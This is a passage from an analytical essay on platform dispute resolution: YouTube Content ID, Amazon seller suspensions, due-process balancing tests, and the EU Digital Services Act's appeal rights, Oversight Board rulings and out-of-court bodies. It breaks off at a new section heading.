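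Record labels deal with YouTube constantly, while many uploaders will dispute a claim once or never. YouTube might lose one channel if it angers the cellist, but if it angers a label, it risks a lawsuit over the whole catalogue, and damages on 1,000 works at the maximum rate would come to $150 million. It may also lose the right to use the label's music.

The largest rightsholders have used this position to negotiate their own rules. *Privatizing Copyright*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that confidential contracts have largely replaced the notice-and-takedown statute on YouTube and Facebook. YouTube began negotiating with companies including Time Warner, Disney and EMI in 2006. Content ID, which followed, lets owners block a video before anyone sees it, which the statute does not let them do. According to the article, the contracts also remove fair use, and their confidentiality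 prevents users from reading the terms that govern their posts.

Platforms accept stricter rules than the law requires because a contract is more predictable than litigation. The contract releases them from liability, while the exact limits of the safe harbour took years of expensive lawsuits to work out. The contract also makes it safer to sell targeted advertising, because the safe harbour protects only hosts that do not know about an infringement, and a company that tracks what its users watch may find it hard to prove that it did not know.

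The contracts are secret, so *Privatizing Copyright* relies on court filings, news reports and leaks, particularly a 2018 agreement between Facebook and music publishers, and the terms may have changed. Uploaders also benefit from these deals, since most Content ID claims leave the video up, but they had no part in the negotiations. Police officers have played Disney songs while people filmed them, apparently hoping that platforms would block the footage.

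Amazon's merchants have a different weakness, which is that many depend on a single marketplace. Third-party merchants make more than half of Amazon's sales, and nearly three-quarters of them have between one and five employees. When Van Loo described the system in 2020, Amazon deactivated merchants' accounts if more than 1 per cent of their orders were "defective", meaning that the buyer left one or two stars, filed a claim with Amazon or asked a card company to reverse the payment.

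A rule like that is harder on small sellers, even if Amazon applies it identically to everyone. Suppose two sellers each have a long-run defect rate of 0.5 per cent. A seller with 100 orders exceeds the limit with two unhappy buyers, which would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. A seller with 10,000 orders would need 101 unhappy buyers to exceed it, which would almost never happen.

A merchant suspended by Amazon must argue for reinstatement in a "plan of action". In some disputes, such as those over fake reviews, the procedure favours sellers who admit guilt and explain how they will change. An innocent seller whose income has stopped therefore has good reason to confess. Law firms and consultants now specialise in winning accounts back. One consultant, a former Amazon employee, described clients who might have to lay off a dozen people if their accounts were not restored. Amazon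 may lose little by suspending one of many merchants who sell similar goods, but it risks buyers' trust if it keeps a bad one.

Van Loo cautions that it is hard to know how representative any one merchant's story is. Amazon also gave up some control over infringement claims between sellers in 2019, when it launched a procedure in which outside patent lawyers decide them.

YouTube's creators often feel equally stuck. One told EFF, "For what I do, there is nowhere else." *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* analysed 135 complaint videos and found that almost nobody proposed leaving YouTube. Creators discussed formal appeals in 74 of the videos and going public in 68. In 37, they asked viewers or other creators to spread the word. The music teacher Rick Beato concluded that "the only recourse is to go to Twitter".

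Public complaint can work because it makes a mistake more damaging to the company, but it works only for people with an audience. Half of the videos the researchers studied had more than 50,000 views, though they found most of them through keyword searches, which may favour popular videos, and complaints that nobody watched would be hard to find. Some people get help by luck instead. One suspended Facebook user who had no other way to reach a person asked for the account back on the company's job application site. An employee in human resources said this was the wrong place to ask, then fixed the problem.

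### The platforms' reply

Platforms argue that these procedures protect ordinary users, and that more people would contest decisions if they were often wrong. YouTube used the low dispute rate in its first copyright transparency report as evidence that errors were rare, and said that its process offered "real recourse". A low rate can also mean that people have given up. EFF spoke to a music reviewer who accepts every claim rather than spend months fighting, and so loses most or all of the direct income from the videos.

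The argument for selective access is stronger, because YouTube finds much more abuse on its public form than in its restricted tools. But YouTube could keep the restriction and still judge the easier disputes itself, instead of leaving them to the claimant.

Acting quickly can also be right when the evidence is uncertain. If buyers report that a merchant's phone chargers catch fire, Amazon should probably stop sales long before it is 50 per cent sure the reports are true, because a fire is much worse than a few lost days of business. A company that bore everyone's losses would do the same, so a low threshold for acting does not by itself show bias. But Amazon may also apply a low threshold when a rival invents a complaint about a harmless puppy toy, because the merchant bears most of the loss from that mistake.

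An AI company could not rely on the same defence when it rejects claims for compensation. Suspending a merchant can protect buyers, and limiting access to Content ID protects uploaders, but quickly rejecting an honest claim protects only the company's own money. If few people contested its refusals, that might mean only that a lawsuit would have cost more than they had lost.

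## Notice, reasons and appeals inside the platform

When a company decides a claim in which it has a stake, requiring it to follow due process gives the claimant some protection. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only governments, so a platform does not violate it by closing an account without notice or explanation. But American courts have spent decades working out how much procedure officials owe people, and much of their reasoning also applies to private decisions.

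### What a fair procedure contains

Suppose a baker takes most of her orders through Instagram and finds that Meta has closed her account. A fair procedure would start with a notice that names the rule Meta says she broke. It would give the reasons, for example that software identified one of her photographs as a drug advertisement, and let her see that photograph. She could then answer that the bags of white powder held icing sugar. Someone who had not made the first decision and had no stake in the result would consider her answer before she lost her customers.

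These protections depend on one another. If Meta told her only that she had broken its rules on illegal goods, she would not know to mention the sugar.

Few decision-makers are wholly independent, so courts look at how large their stake in the outcome is. In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1997) upheld a system in which the city hired private lawyers part-time to rule on parking tickets. The city's director of revenue could fire them at will, but they earned $35 an hour whatever they decided. Posner contrasted them with a mayor who judged traffic cases in a village that got between a third and a half of its revenue from the resulting fines and forfeitures, an arrangement the Supreme Court had found unfair in 1972. A platform reviewer on a fixed salary resembles the Chicago lawyers, while one whose manager sets targets for reducing payouts is closer to the mayor.

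### The balancing test

No government could afford a full trial for every parking ticket. American courts decide how much procedure a dispute requires with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972, a state agency concluded from medical reports that Eldridge, who was receiving disability benefits, had recovered. It wrote to him with its reasons, he disputed them by letter, and his payments stopped. He could have had an oral hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before his payments stopped, a right the Court had given welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

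The Court weighed three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the justices assumed he needed the money less urgently than a welfare recipient would. They thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. They also warned that spending money on hearings might leave less for people who deserved benefits.

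Justice Brennan dissented and called the first assumption speculative. After the payments stopped, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the family slept in one bed. A successful appeal would have brought retroactive payments, but appeals took more than a year.

Posner (1982), in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, read the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. On that reading, an extra step is worth having when

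(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

Here p₀ is the chance of a wrongful decision without the step, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the harm a wrongful decision does, and c is the cost of the step.

In the Chicago case, drivers wanted the police officer who had written the ticket to attend the hearing. Posner supposed that this would halve an innocent driver's chance of losing, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The average fine was $55, so the officer's presence would save an innocent driver about $1.38 on average. He estimated that officers would spend 134,000 hours a year attending 134,000 requested hearings, or about an hour for each $1.38 saved.

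Posner gave the city no credit for allowing drivers to appeal to a court, which he called "an illusory remedy" because filing the appeal cost $200 and the largest possible fine was $100. A cellist who disputes a Content ID claim has a similar problem if she must risk a copyright strike to recover a few dollars.

### A small claim and a permanent ban

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record label's mistaken claim would cost the cellist $12 in advertising income if upheld. For $4, YouTube could have someone listen to both recordings, cutting the chance of a wrong result from 30 to 5 per cent. The review would save her $3 on average, so it would not be worth the $4.

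But if the same reference file has caught 200 other recordings, a reviewer who corrected the file could save the uploaders about $600 for the same $4. When individual losses are small, looking for the faults that cause many of them makes more sense than reviewing each one.

Suppose that losing her account would cost the baker $10,000 in orders, and that a careful human review costs $25 and cuts the chance of a wrongful ban from 10 to 6 per cent. The review saves her $400 on average, 16 times its cost, and would break even if it prevented only one wrongful ban in 400 cases. But the company might skip it anyway, because the loss falls on the baker.

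The formula also helps decide whether review should come before or after the ban. In *Sutton*, Milwaukee towed illegally parked cars without warning their owners. Posner accepted this because a warned owner would have moved the car, and because the city had agreed to offer a hearing within one business day of the tow. By the same reasoning, a platform can immediately close an account that threatens someone's life and hear the owner right afterwards. It has less excuse for closing the baker's account before a review, because it could hide the photograph while it checked.

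### Dignity and trust

Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the test focuses on technique and neglects the values that due process serves. If the baker used her account only to talk to friends, her financial loss would be close to zero, and the test would justify hardly any procedure. She might still feel that a company that publicly treats her as a drug dealer owes her an explanation, even if the explanation changes nothing.

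Verfassungsblog (2024) quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list reasons for requiring human reviewers. These include protecting the dignity of the people affected and justifying decisions, as well as correcting errors.

A defender of the formula could add a value for dignity, v, to the left-hand side. The cellist's review would then pass if being heard were worth more than $1 to her. But somebody has to choose v, and a company that pays for the reviews has an incentive to choose a low number. Giving users reasons, by contrast, costs very little even for a $12 claim, because software that removes a post has already recorded which rule it applied.

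Experiments only partly support the idea that people value procedure for its own sake. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation decisions. None of them made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy to participants than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to automation and inconsistent enforcement, which reviewing one post again cannot fix.

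Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed moderation decisions to American Facebook users. They randomly varied whether the decision-maker was described as paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

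Explanations may do more to change behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from people worked no better than those from bots. The study was observational, and moderators chose when to explain, so users who received explanations may have differed in other ways.

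These results suggest that a company cannot gain much trust by adding an appeal button. Appeals can still be useful, because one that restores the baker's account helps her even if her opinion of Meta doesn't improve.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' material to send a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops a user's payments or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts, identify the law or term of service the company relied on, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. It must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect, and it names the person who complained only if strictly necessary. Companies need not explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising, because an explanation might help spammers.

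Article 20 requires online platforms, except small firms, to offer a free electronic system where users can contest a decision for at least six months after it is made. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform left the post up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way and give a reasoned reply. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which cannot be fully automated.

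The baker would therefore have a right to notice, reasons and a reply. However, Article 20 sets no deadline in days, and the reviewer can be an employee of the company that banned her. Platforms are also usually enforcing their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions, rather than responding to requests to remove illegal content.

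Over two years, users exercised their right to complain by contesting about 165 million decisions inside the platforms. The platforms reversed almost 50 million of them at no charge to the user, a reversal rate of about 30 per cent, though this is not an error rate.

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's complaints systems did not work as the law intends, because users could not explain their appeals or support them with evidence. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

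### Why reversal rates differ

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the reports that the largest platforms filed for July to December 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints, though reversal rates varied very widely.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
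| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The companies supplied these numbers themselves and define a complaint differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. The overall rate also depends on which companies disclose outcomes. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. If it had rejected them all, the overall rate would have been 28 per cent.

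Maynard suggests that marketplaces often restore products after a second look, which is plausible but does not explain why the decisions change. Sellers may supply new information. For example, a marketplace may correctly remove a toy for lacking a safety certificate, then restore it when the seller sends one. The Supreme Court made the same point about disability benefits. Because claimants could submit fresh evidence at any stage, a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. In that case, the reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for one group of appeals but 12.2 per cent for all denials.

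The effort of appealing also affects the share of appeals that succeed. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate platforms, explains that one-click appeals attract many users with little chance of success, while longer forms filter them out. Suppose that two services each wrongly remove 100 items and decide every appeal correctly. The first offers one-click appeals, and 60 wronged users appeal along with 540 who broke the rules. The second requires users to upload documents, and only 45 wronged users and five others appeal. The first service would reverse 10 per cent of appeals and the second 90 per cent, although they made the same number of mistakes and the first corrected more of them.

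YouTube's low reversal rate could therefore reflect many weak complaints. It reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than 90 per cent of all such suspensions by the largest platforms. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded. TSPA notes that companies commonly use the same tools and systems for appeals as for first decisions. This keeps results consistent, but it can also repeat the original mistakes, which would lower the reversal rate.

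### The Oversight Board's ruling on account bans

Closed accounts have been a frequent complaint to the Oversight Board since it began taking cases in 2020, but its rules do not let it hear appeals from banned users. Its first ruling on a ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), came in a case that Meta referred. The Board upheld the permanent closure of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts had shown a bullseye over a female journalist's face.

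The ban was an easy decision, but Meta was slow to reach it. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they had to escalate the matter twice before the company dealt with the threats. The Board said that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse, and that earlier action might have given the account's owner more chances to change his behaviour.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from other people whose accounts Meta had closed. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they could not appeal, or that their appeals were rejected within moments. Some said they had opened a new account to pay for Meta's subscription service, which includes customer support, but Meta closed that account too because they were already banned. The comments describe similar failures of notice and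 appeal, but they do not show how often Meta gets bans wrong, because people with a grievance are more likely to write in.

Meta's published rules would not have helped them much. A single "egregious" violation can end an account, while lesser ones add strikes toward a limit. The Board found this distinction hard to follow. Five strikes could lead to a 30-day restriction on posting according to one Meta page, and ten according to another. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban was losing the ability to broadcast live, which is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. If the baker had 600 followers, Meta would have no penalty to apply between a warning and a permanent ban. The Board suggested letting such users read but not post for a set time.

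Since the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. It said companies should publish the thresholds for each penalty, disclose the role of automation and governments, and let users give written reasons for an appeal. Banned users should still be able to see those reasons and appeal after they lose access. The Board said appeals do not work "if they run the same decision through the same automated process", and wanted people to review borderline cases. SMEX, a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, pointed out that the Board had recommended in October 2025 that reviewers should not hear appeals against their own decisions.

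The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another referral on 2 December. Meta had closed an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders and whose name included a racial slur, although the account had posted nothing else. Its owner never appealed to Meta, and the Board had no statement from the owner in the June case either. Neither case is a good test of how Meta treats banned users who say it made a mistake.

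### Reviewing cases or reviewing the system

Appeals help only the people who file them. IRRPP's *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets* found that drivers in Chicago contest only 7 per cent of wrongly issued tickets, so even perfect hearings would leave the other 93 per cent uncorrected.

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that lawmakers have concentrated too much on individual cases. On this view, moderation is mass administration, and the most important decisions are made before any case arises. For example, engineers choose how sure software must be before it removes a post, which determines whether it will mostly remove too much or too little. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100,000 posts a month. If 5 per cent of the wronged users appeal and 80 per cent of them win, appeals restore 4,000 posts. A better setting that cut wrongful removals by a tenth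 would prevent 10,000 removals without anyone having to complain. Douek proposes annual moderation plans, quality checks and audits under a government agency, and criticises an emphasis on individual rights that can produce "process theater".

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars had described moderation as a system for years, and that individual decisions are part of any such system. She worries that having to choose between the two would undo procedural protections that advocates fought to win. She also doubts that audits would avoid the problem of theatre, citing factory research that found workers hid more when managers watched them more closely. Her strongest objection is to the agency, because a government that could define the "quality" of moderation would have power over its citizens' speech. That objection has less force for refund disputes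 or injury claims, where governments already set the rules.

Appeals can also reveal faults in the system. A platform that reads the baker's answer may discover that its software mistakes icing sugar for drugs. A random sample might miss this error if it included few bakers. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews platforms' decisions, told Courthouse News that the centre was beginning to see recurring failures across thousands of disputes. Appeals reveal such failures only if someone looks for patterns in them. If the company restored the baker's account without fixing its software, it would soon make the same mistake with another baker.

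The balancing test suggests using both methods, in proportions that depend on the stakes. In disputes as small as the cellist's $12, sampling claims and correcting reference files will usually prevent more harm per dollar than giving each uploader a hearing. A permanent ban or a claim for a serious loss justifies individual review as well. An audit might halve a chatbot's false accusations next year, but the solar contractor who lost business over one this year would still need someone to hear his claim and assess his loss.

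## Independent review bodies and whether platforms obey them

A user who loses an Instagram account can appeal to Meta, but Meta decides that appeal too. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets users take the dispute to an independent dispute settlement body. These bodies began hearing cases in 2024 and have ruled for users in most cases. Platforms have often failed to send them the evidence, and Meta has carried out few of the rulings that one of them tracked.

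### From certificate to ruling

An organisation based in the EU needs a certificate from its national regulator to hear disputes. Under the conditions listed in the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, it must be independent of platforms and complainants, including financially, and have expertise in the disputes it handles. It must pay its members the same whatever they decide, accept complaints online and publish its rules of procedure. A certificate lasts up to five years and is valid in all 27 member states, though it may cover only some subjects or languages.

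The baker could complain that Meta closed her account, and someone who reported an abusive post could complain that Meta left it up. The complainant, not the platform, chooses the body, which can be in another country.

The law lets a body charge users a nominal fee, which the platform refunds if the user wins. But Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. A body may not charge the platform more than the body's own costs. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the body finds that the user acted in manifest bad faith.

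A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex dispute. Its ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith. The law does not define that duty. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Dublin body Appeals Centre Europe, thinks it means platforms should consider each ruling and consistently tell the body and the user whether they have carried it out (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). The baker can still go to court whatever the outcome.

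### How the Oversight Board differs

Meta set up the Oversight Board voluntarily and funds it through a trust, so it cannot simply withdraw the money after a ruling it dislikes. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear and takes very few, favoring those that raise wider questions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether to restore or remove a post, unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

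Under Article 21, by contrast, anyone with a dispute in a body's field can get a ruling, but the platform may refuse to follow it. Meta can promise to obey the Board partly because a binding ruling on one post commits the company to almost nothing beyond that post. Obeying thousands of outside rulings a year would be a greater burden, and EU lawmakers had another reason to leave them non-binding. According to Sullivan and colleagues, experts and policymakers feared that binding rulings would in effect privatise the courts.

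Since the Board does not hear appeals from banned users, the baker would have to use an Article 21 body.

The largest of these, Appeals Centre Europe, grew out of the Oversight Board. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) discloses a one-time start-up grant from the Oversight Board Trust, and Hughes was the Board's founding director. The centre is a non-profit with no corporate owner, and it now charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides.

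### A year at Appeals Centre Europe

The centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). It could accept about 12,400 of them, and the rest fell outside its scope or lacked information. It does not take copyright disputes, so the cellist would have to find another body. It also excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it could not help the people who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them of posting it.

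When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the post is still online, staff can review it through the user's link instead.

By the end of March the centre had made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Of these, 7,378 were defaults. Staff saw the content in the other 2,907 and ruled against the platform in 1,714, or 59 per cent. The results depended heavily on the kind of dispute:

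| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a reported post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Suspensions became the centre's largest category of dispute soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. Individual users submitted more than 14,000 requests, including some outside its remit. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2 per cent. In the rest, the centre probably never saw the content at issue.

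A review can produce a quick and sensible result when the platform cooperates. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March. In another case, TikTok sent the centre a Dutch user's video praising someone who threw a brick into an apartment, and the centre agreed with TikTok's decision to close the account.

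### What the overturn rates mean

The 59 per cent figure covers only people who knew about the centre and thought a dispute worth their time, a tiny and unusual minority of the users who contest platforms' decisions. Like any reversal rate, it does not measure how often platforms decide wrongly.

Three campaign groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, rather than ordinary users, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which staff saw the content, over a third of the total. They were looking for hate speech that platforms had missed, and the centre agreed with them 68 per cent of the time. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84 per cent of its cases. That is useful evidence that moderation in Slovak has gaps, but much weaker evidence of how often a platform wrongly leaves up an average post.

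The defaults create even more uncertainty about how often the platforms were wrong. Their error rate across the 10,285 disputes would be 17 per cent if they had been right in every case they failed to document, and 88 per cent if they had been wrong in all of those cases.

A rough estimate can narrow this range. About 5,000 of the defaults concerned suspended accounts, 1,200 concerned removed posts and 1,100 concerned posts left up. If the centre had ruled on these as it did on the similar cases it could see, the platforms would have lost about 47 per cent of all the disputes. The estimate is lower than 59 per cent because suspension cases, which platforms usually won, make up a much larger share of all the disputes. But it assumes that the cases platforms documented resemble the ones they did not. A company might send the content when it expects to win, and it might lose track of the content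 most often when its original decision was careless.

Other counts give different rates. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, the bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52 per cent of the platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's latest report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, which overlaps with the period of its previous report by six months. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre ruled against the platform in 74 per cent of the nearly 5,000 decisions in which it saw the content.

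Scams explain only a little of the rise from 59 per cent. If 1,000 of the 5,000 cases were about scams and platforms lost 86 per cent of them, they would still have lost about 71 per cent of the rest. Moderation may have got worse, or campaign groups may have become better at choosing cases, and the overturn rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### How often platforms carry out the rulings

User Rights, a body in Berlin, has tracked what happens after its rulings more systematically than most. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of cases concluded in 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The figure was 72.1 per cent in cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. Many of the other rulings went against platforms because they had not sent enough information.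 In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply it, 66 per cent of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant.

User Rights measures compliance in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the content ends up as User Rights recommended, which was nearly 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. This measure somewhat overstates compliance because it includes rulings in the platform's favour, which require no action, and cases where the platform corrected itself before a ruling. The second is how often complainants get what they asked for, meaning that the platform lifts a restriction or removes a post. This was 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta.

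A complainant's chance of a remedy probably depended far more on the platform than on the strength of the complaint. Stronger complaints against TikTok are unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between TikTok and Meta, because User Rights found against platforms in most cases it reviewed fully.

The Dublin centre has less complete records. Its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, found that Meta had carried out about half of the adverse rulings it responded to, or around 100 cases. TikTok had responded to 20 and carried out ten. Those rates leave out every ruling that a platform ignored, so they are probably too high to reflect overall compliance.

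By March 2026 the centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on complaints from the three campaign groups, and knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out. About a third of the rulings agreed with the platform and required no action. The centre thought the posts in the remaining 700 or so should come down, but most stayed up. The centre also ruled against Meta in all 20 of the cases it had reviewed about racist comments after a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, but several of the comments remained on Instagram. A TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine was still online in mid-April, weeks after the complaint.

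Hughes argues that rulings matter even when a platform refuses to follow them, because they can make the company reconsider and because a collection of them reveals faults that one case would not. The DSA also lists following these rulings as one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks their services create for society. A regulator could therefore take a company's refusals into account, although that would do little for the baker in the meantime.

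User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at that stage in 35.8 per cent of completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. These reversals save everyone time and are probably the least contested evidence of error, because the platform itself changed the decision. They do not prove that the original decision was wrong, since a company may find it cheaper to restore a post than to argue about it.

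### Why platforms withhold the evidence

When the Dublin centre published its first report, YouTube had sent it no content, and the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the platform. The company replied that the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network (2025). The concern is reasonable, because a removed post can contain sensitive information about the user and other people, and a reviewer who cannot protect that information should not receive it. But the two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began sending content, so the obstacle was negotiable.

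Platforms also dispute which cases qualify. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, and some platforms have argued that Article 21 does not cover repeated sharing of possibly rule-breaking posts. The centre rejects that argument, but others are also unsure what the law covers. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those it turned away were refused because they fell outside Article 21. Hungary's body refused cases about accounts suspended after hacking because it could not identify a separate decision to review.

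Suspensions are also difficult to review. The Dublin centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, which works for the baker, whose ban began with one photograph. But most of the eligible suspensions it received concerned the platforms' rules about accounts. A ban for running a fake account may be based on how the account behaved, so there may be no single offending post to send. In some cases platforms sent only the short biography from the user's profile, which gave reviewers almost no information.

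This may excuse some of the missing evidence, but a company that closes an account should know why. If Meta cannot find the reason when an outside reviewer asks, the baker can reasonably doubt that anyone checked it when she appealed to Meta.

Some failures are technical. Austria's body reported that a platform's complicated registration process hampered about 44 per cent of its admissible cases. Meta gives users a reference number that lets it find the disputed decision automatically, while TikTok was still searching for decisions by hand in August 2025. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* named the exchange of information as one of five areas needing work, alongside eligibility, fees, telling users about the bodies, and carrying out rulings.

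### Paying the reviewer

Sullivan and colleagues object to how the system is funded. They write from an industry partnership of platforms, whose members pay for the system, but their argument draws on independent research. The maze experiment by Fiala and Husovec, which helped inspire Article 21, tested a different arrangement. The complainant paid a fee large enough to matter. If the complainant won, the platform had to refund the fee, pay the reviewer and obey the decision.

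A refundable fee discourages weak complaints much more than strong ones. Suppose users pay €10 and lose it only if the platform wins. A user with an 80 per cent chance of winning should pay if success is worth more than €2.50 to them, while a user with a 20 per cent chance should pay only if success is worth more than €40. If the platform carries out only one in eight rulings in users' favour, those amounts rise to €20 and €320, so charging users makes much less sense while platforms ignore the rulings.

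Competition has eliminated the fees, because a body that charges loses users to one that doesn't. The Dublin centre announced a €5 fee but never charged it. Italy's body advertised a €10 fee but dropped it. Hungary's regulator set a fee of about €10, then reduced it to zero in March 2026.

Platforms now pay a fee for each dispute, including those they should win, whereas under the experimental design they paid for their mistakes. They can reduce these fees by making fewer bad decisions, but also by making the review bodies harder to find. In its first report, the Dublin centre complained that when TikTok refused to remove a reported post, it mentioned outside review in very small grey text at the bottom of the screen. HateAid (2025), a campaign group against online abuse, tested the largest platforms' reporting, complaint and dispute routes and found "serious deficiencies". Poor design may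 have causes other than money, but the fee gives platforms no reason to improve it.

The fee may also bias reviewers toward complainants. A body's income grows with its cases, and complainants choose where to take them, so a body with a reputation for siding with platforms could lose business. Trademark owners have the same power over the panels that decide domain-name disputes. The rule that members' pay cannot depend on the outcome protects against bias in a single case, but not against an organisation's general incentive to attract complainants. Defaults are a particular worry because a body paid the same for a default as for a full review would profit from a platform's failure to respond.

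The results so far do not look like simple favouritism. The Dublin centre sided with platforms in 41 per cent of the cases it could review and in about two-thirds of the suspensions, and it rejected 69 per cent of complaints that a platform had left misinformation up. Smaller biases would be harder to detect. Because each body attracts different cases, sending the same disputes to several bodies without telling them would be a better test than comparing their published rates.

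The bodies also have financial concerns. Their association, the ODS Network, wants regulators to help them reach "a stable financial foundation" (*Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026)). On 4 December 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence on how the DSA is working, including its out-of-court dispute settlement system (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

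### What makes silence costly

When a company withholds evidence, an obvious response is to rule against it by default, since otherwise it could block a case by doing nothing. Default rulings work in Content ID when a label doesn't answer the cellist's dispute in time, because YouTube controls both the claim and the money. Registrars likewise control the domain names that panels order them to transfer, so neither system needs the loser's cooperation.

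After Meta declined to explain why it closed the baker's account, an Article 21 body could rule by default that the account should be reopened, but only Meta can reopen it. Better access to evidence would make the ruling more convincing, but the baker would still depend on Meta to obey it. Binding rulings made without evidence, however, might return accounts to scammers because a company had lost its records.

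The same two conditions would apply to an outside reviewer hearing the solar contractor's claim against an AI company. The reviewer would need the company's records of what its chatbot told people about the contractor. The contractor would need some assurance of payment, such as a prior agreement by the company to honour the ruling or money already set aside. Without that assurance, the company could ignore the request for records, lose by default and pay him nothing.

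## Removal on request for AI-made intimate images and likenesses

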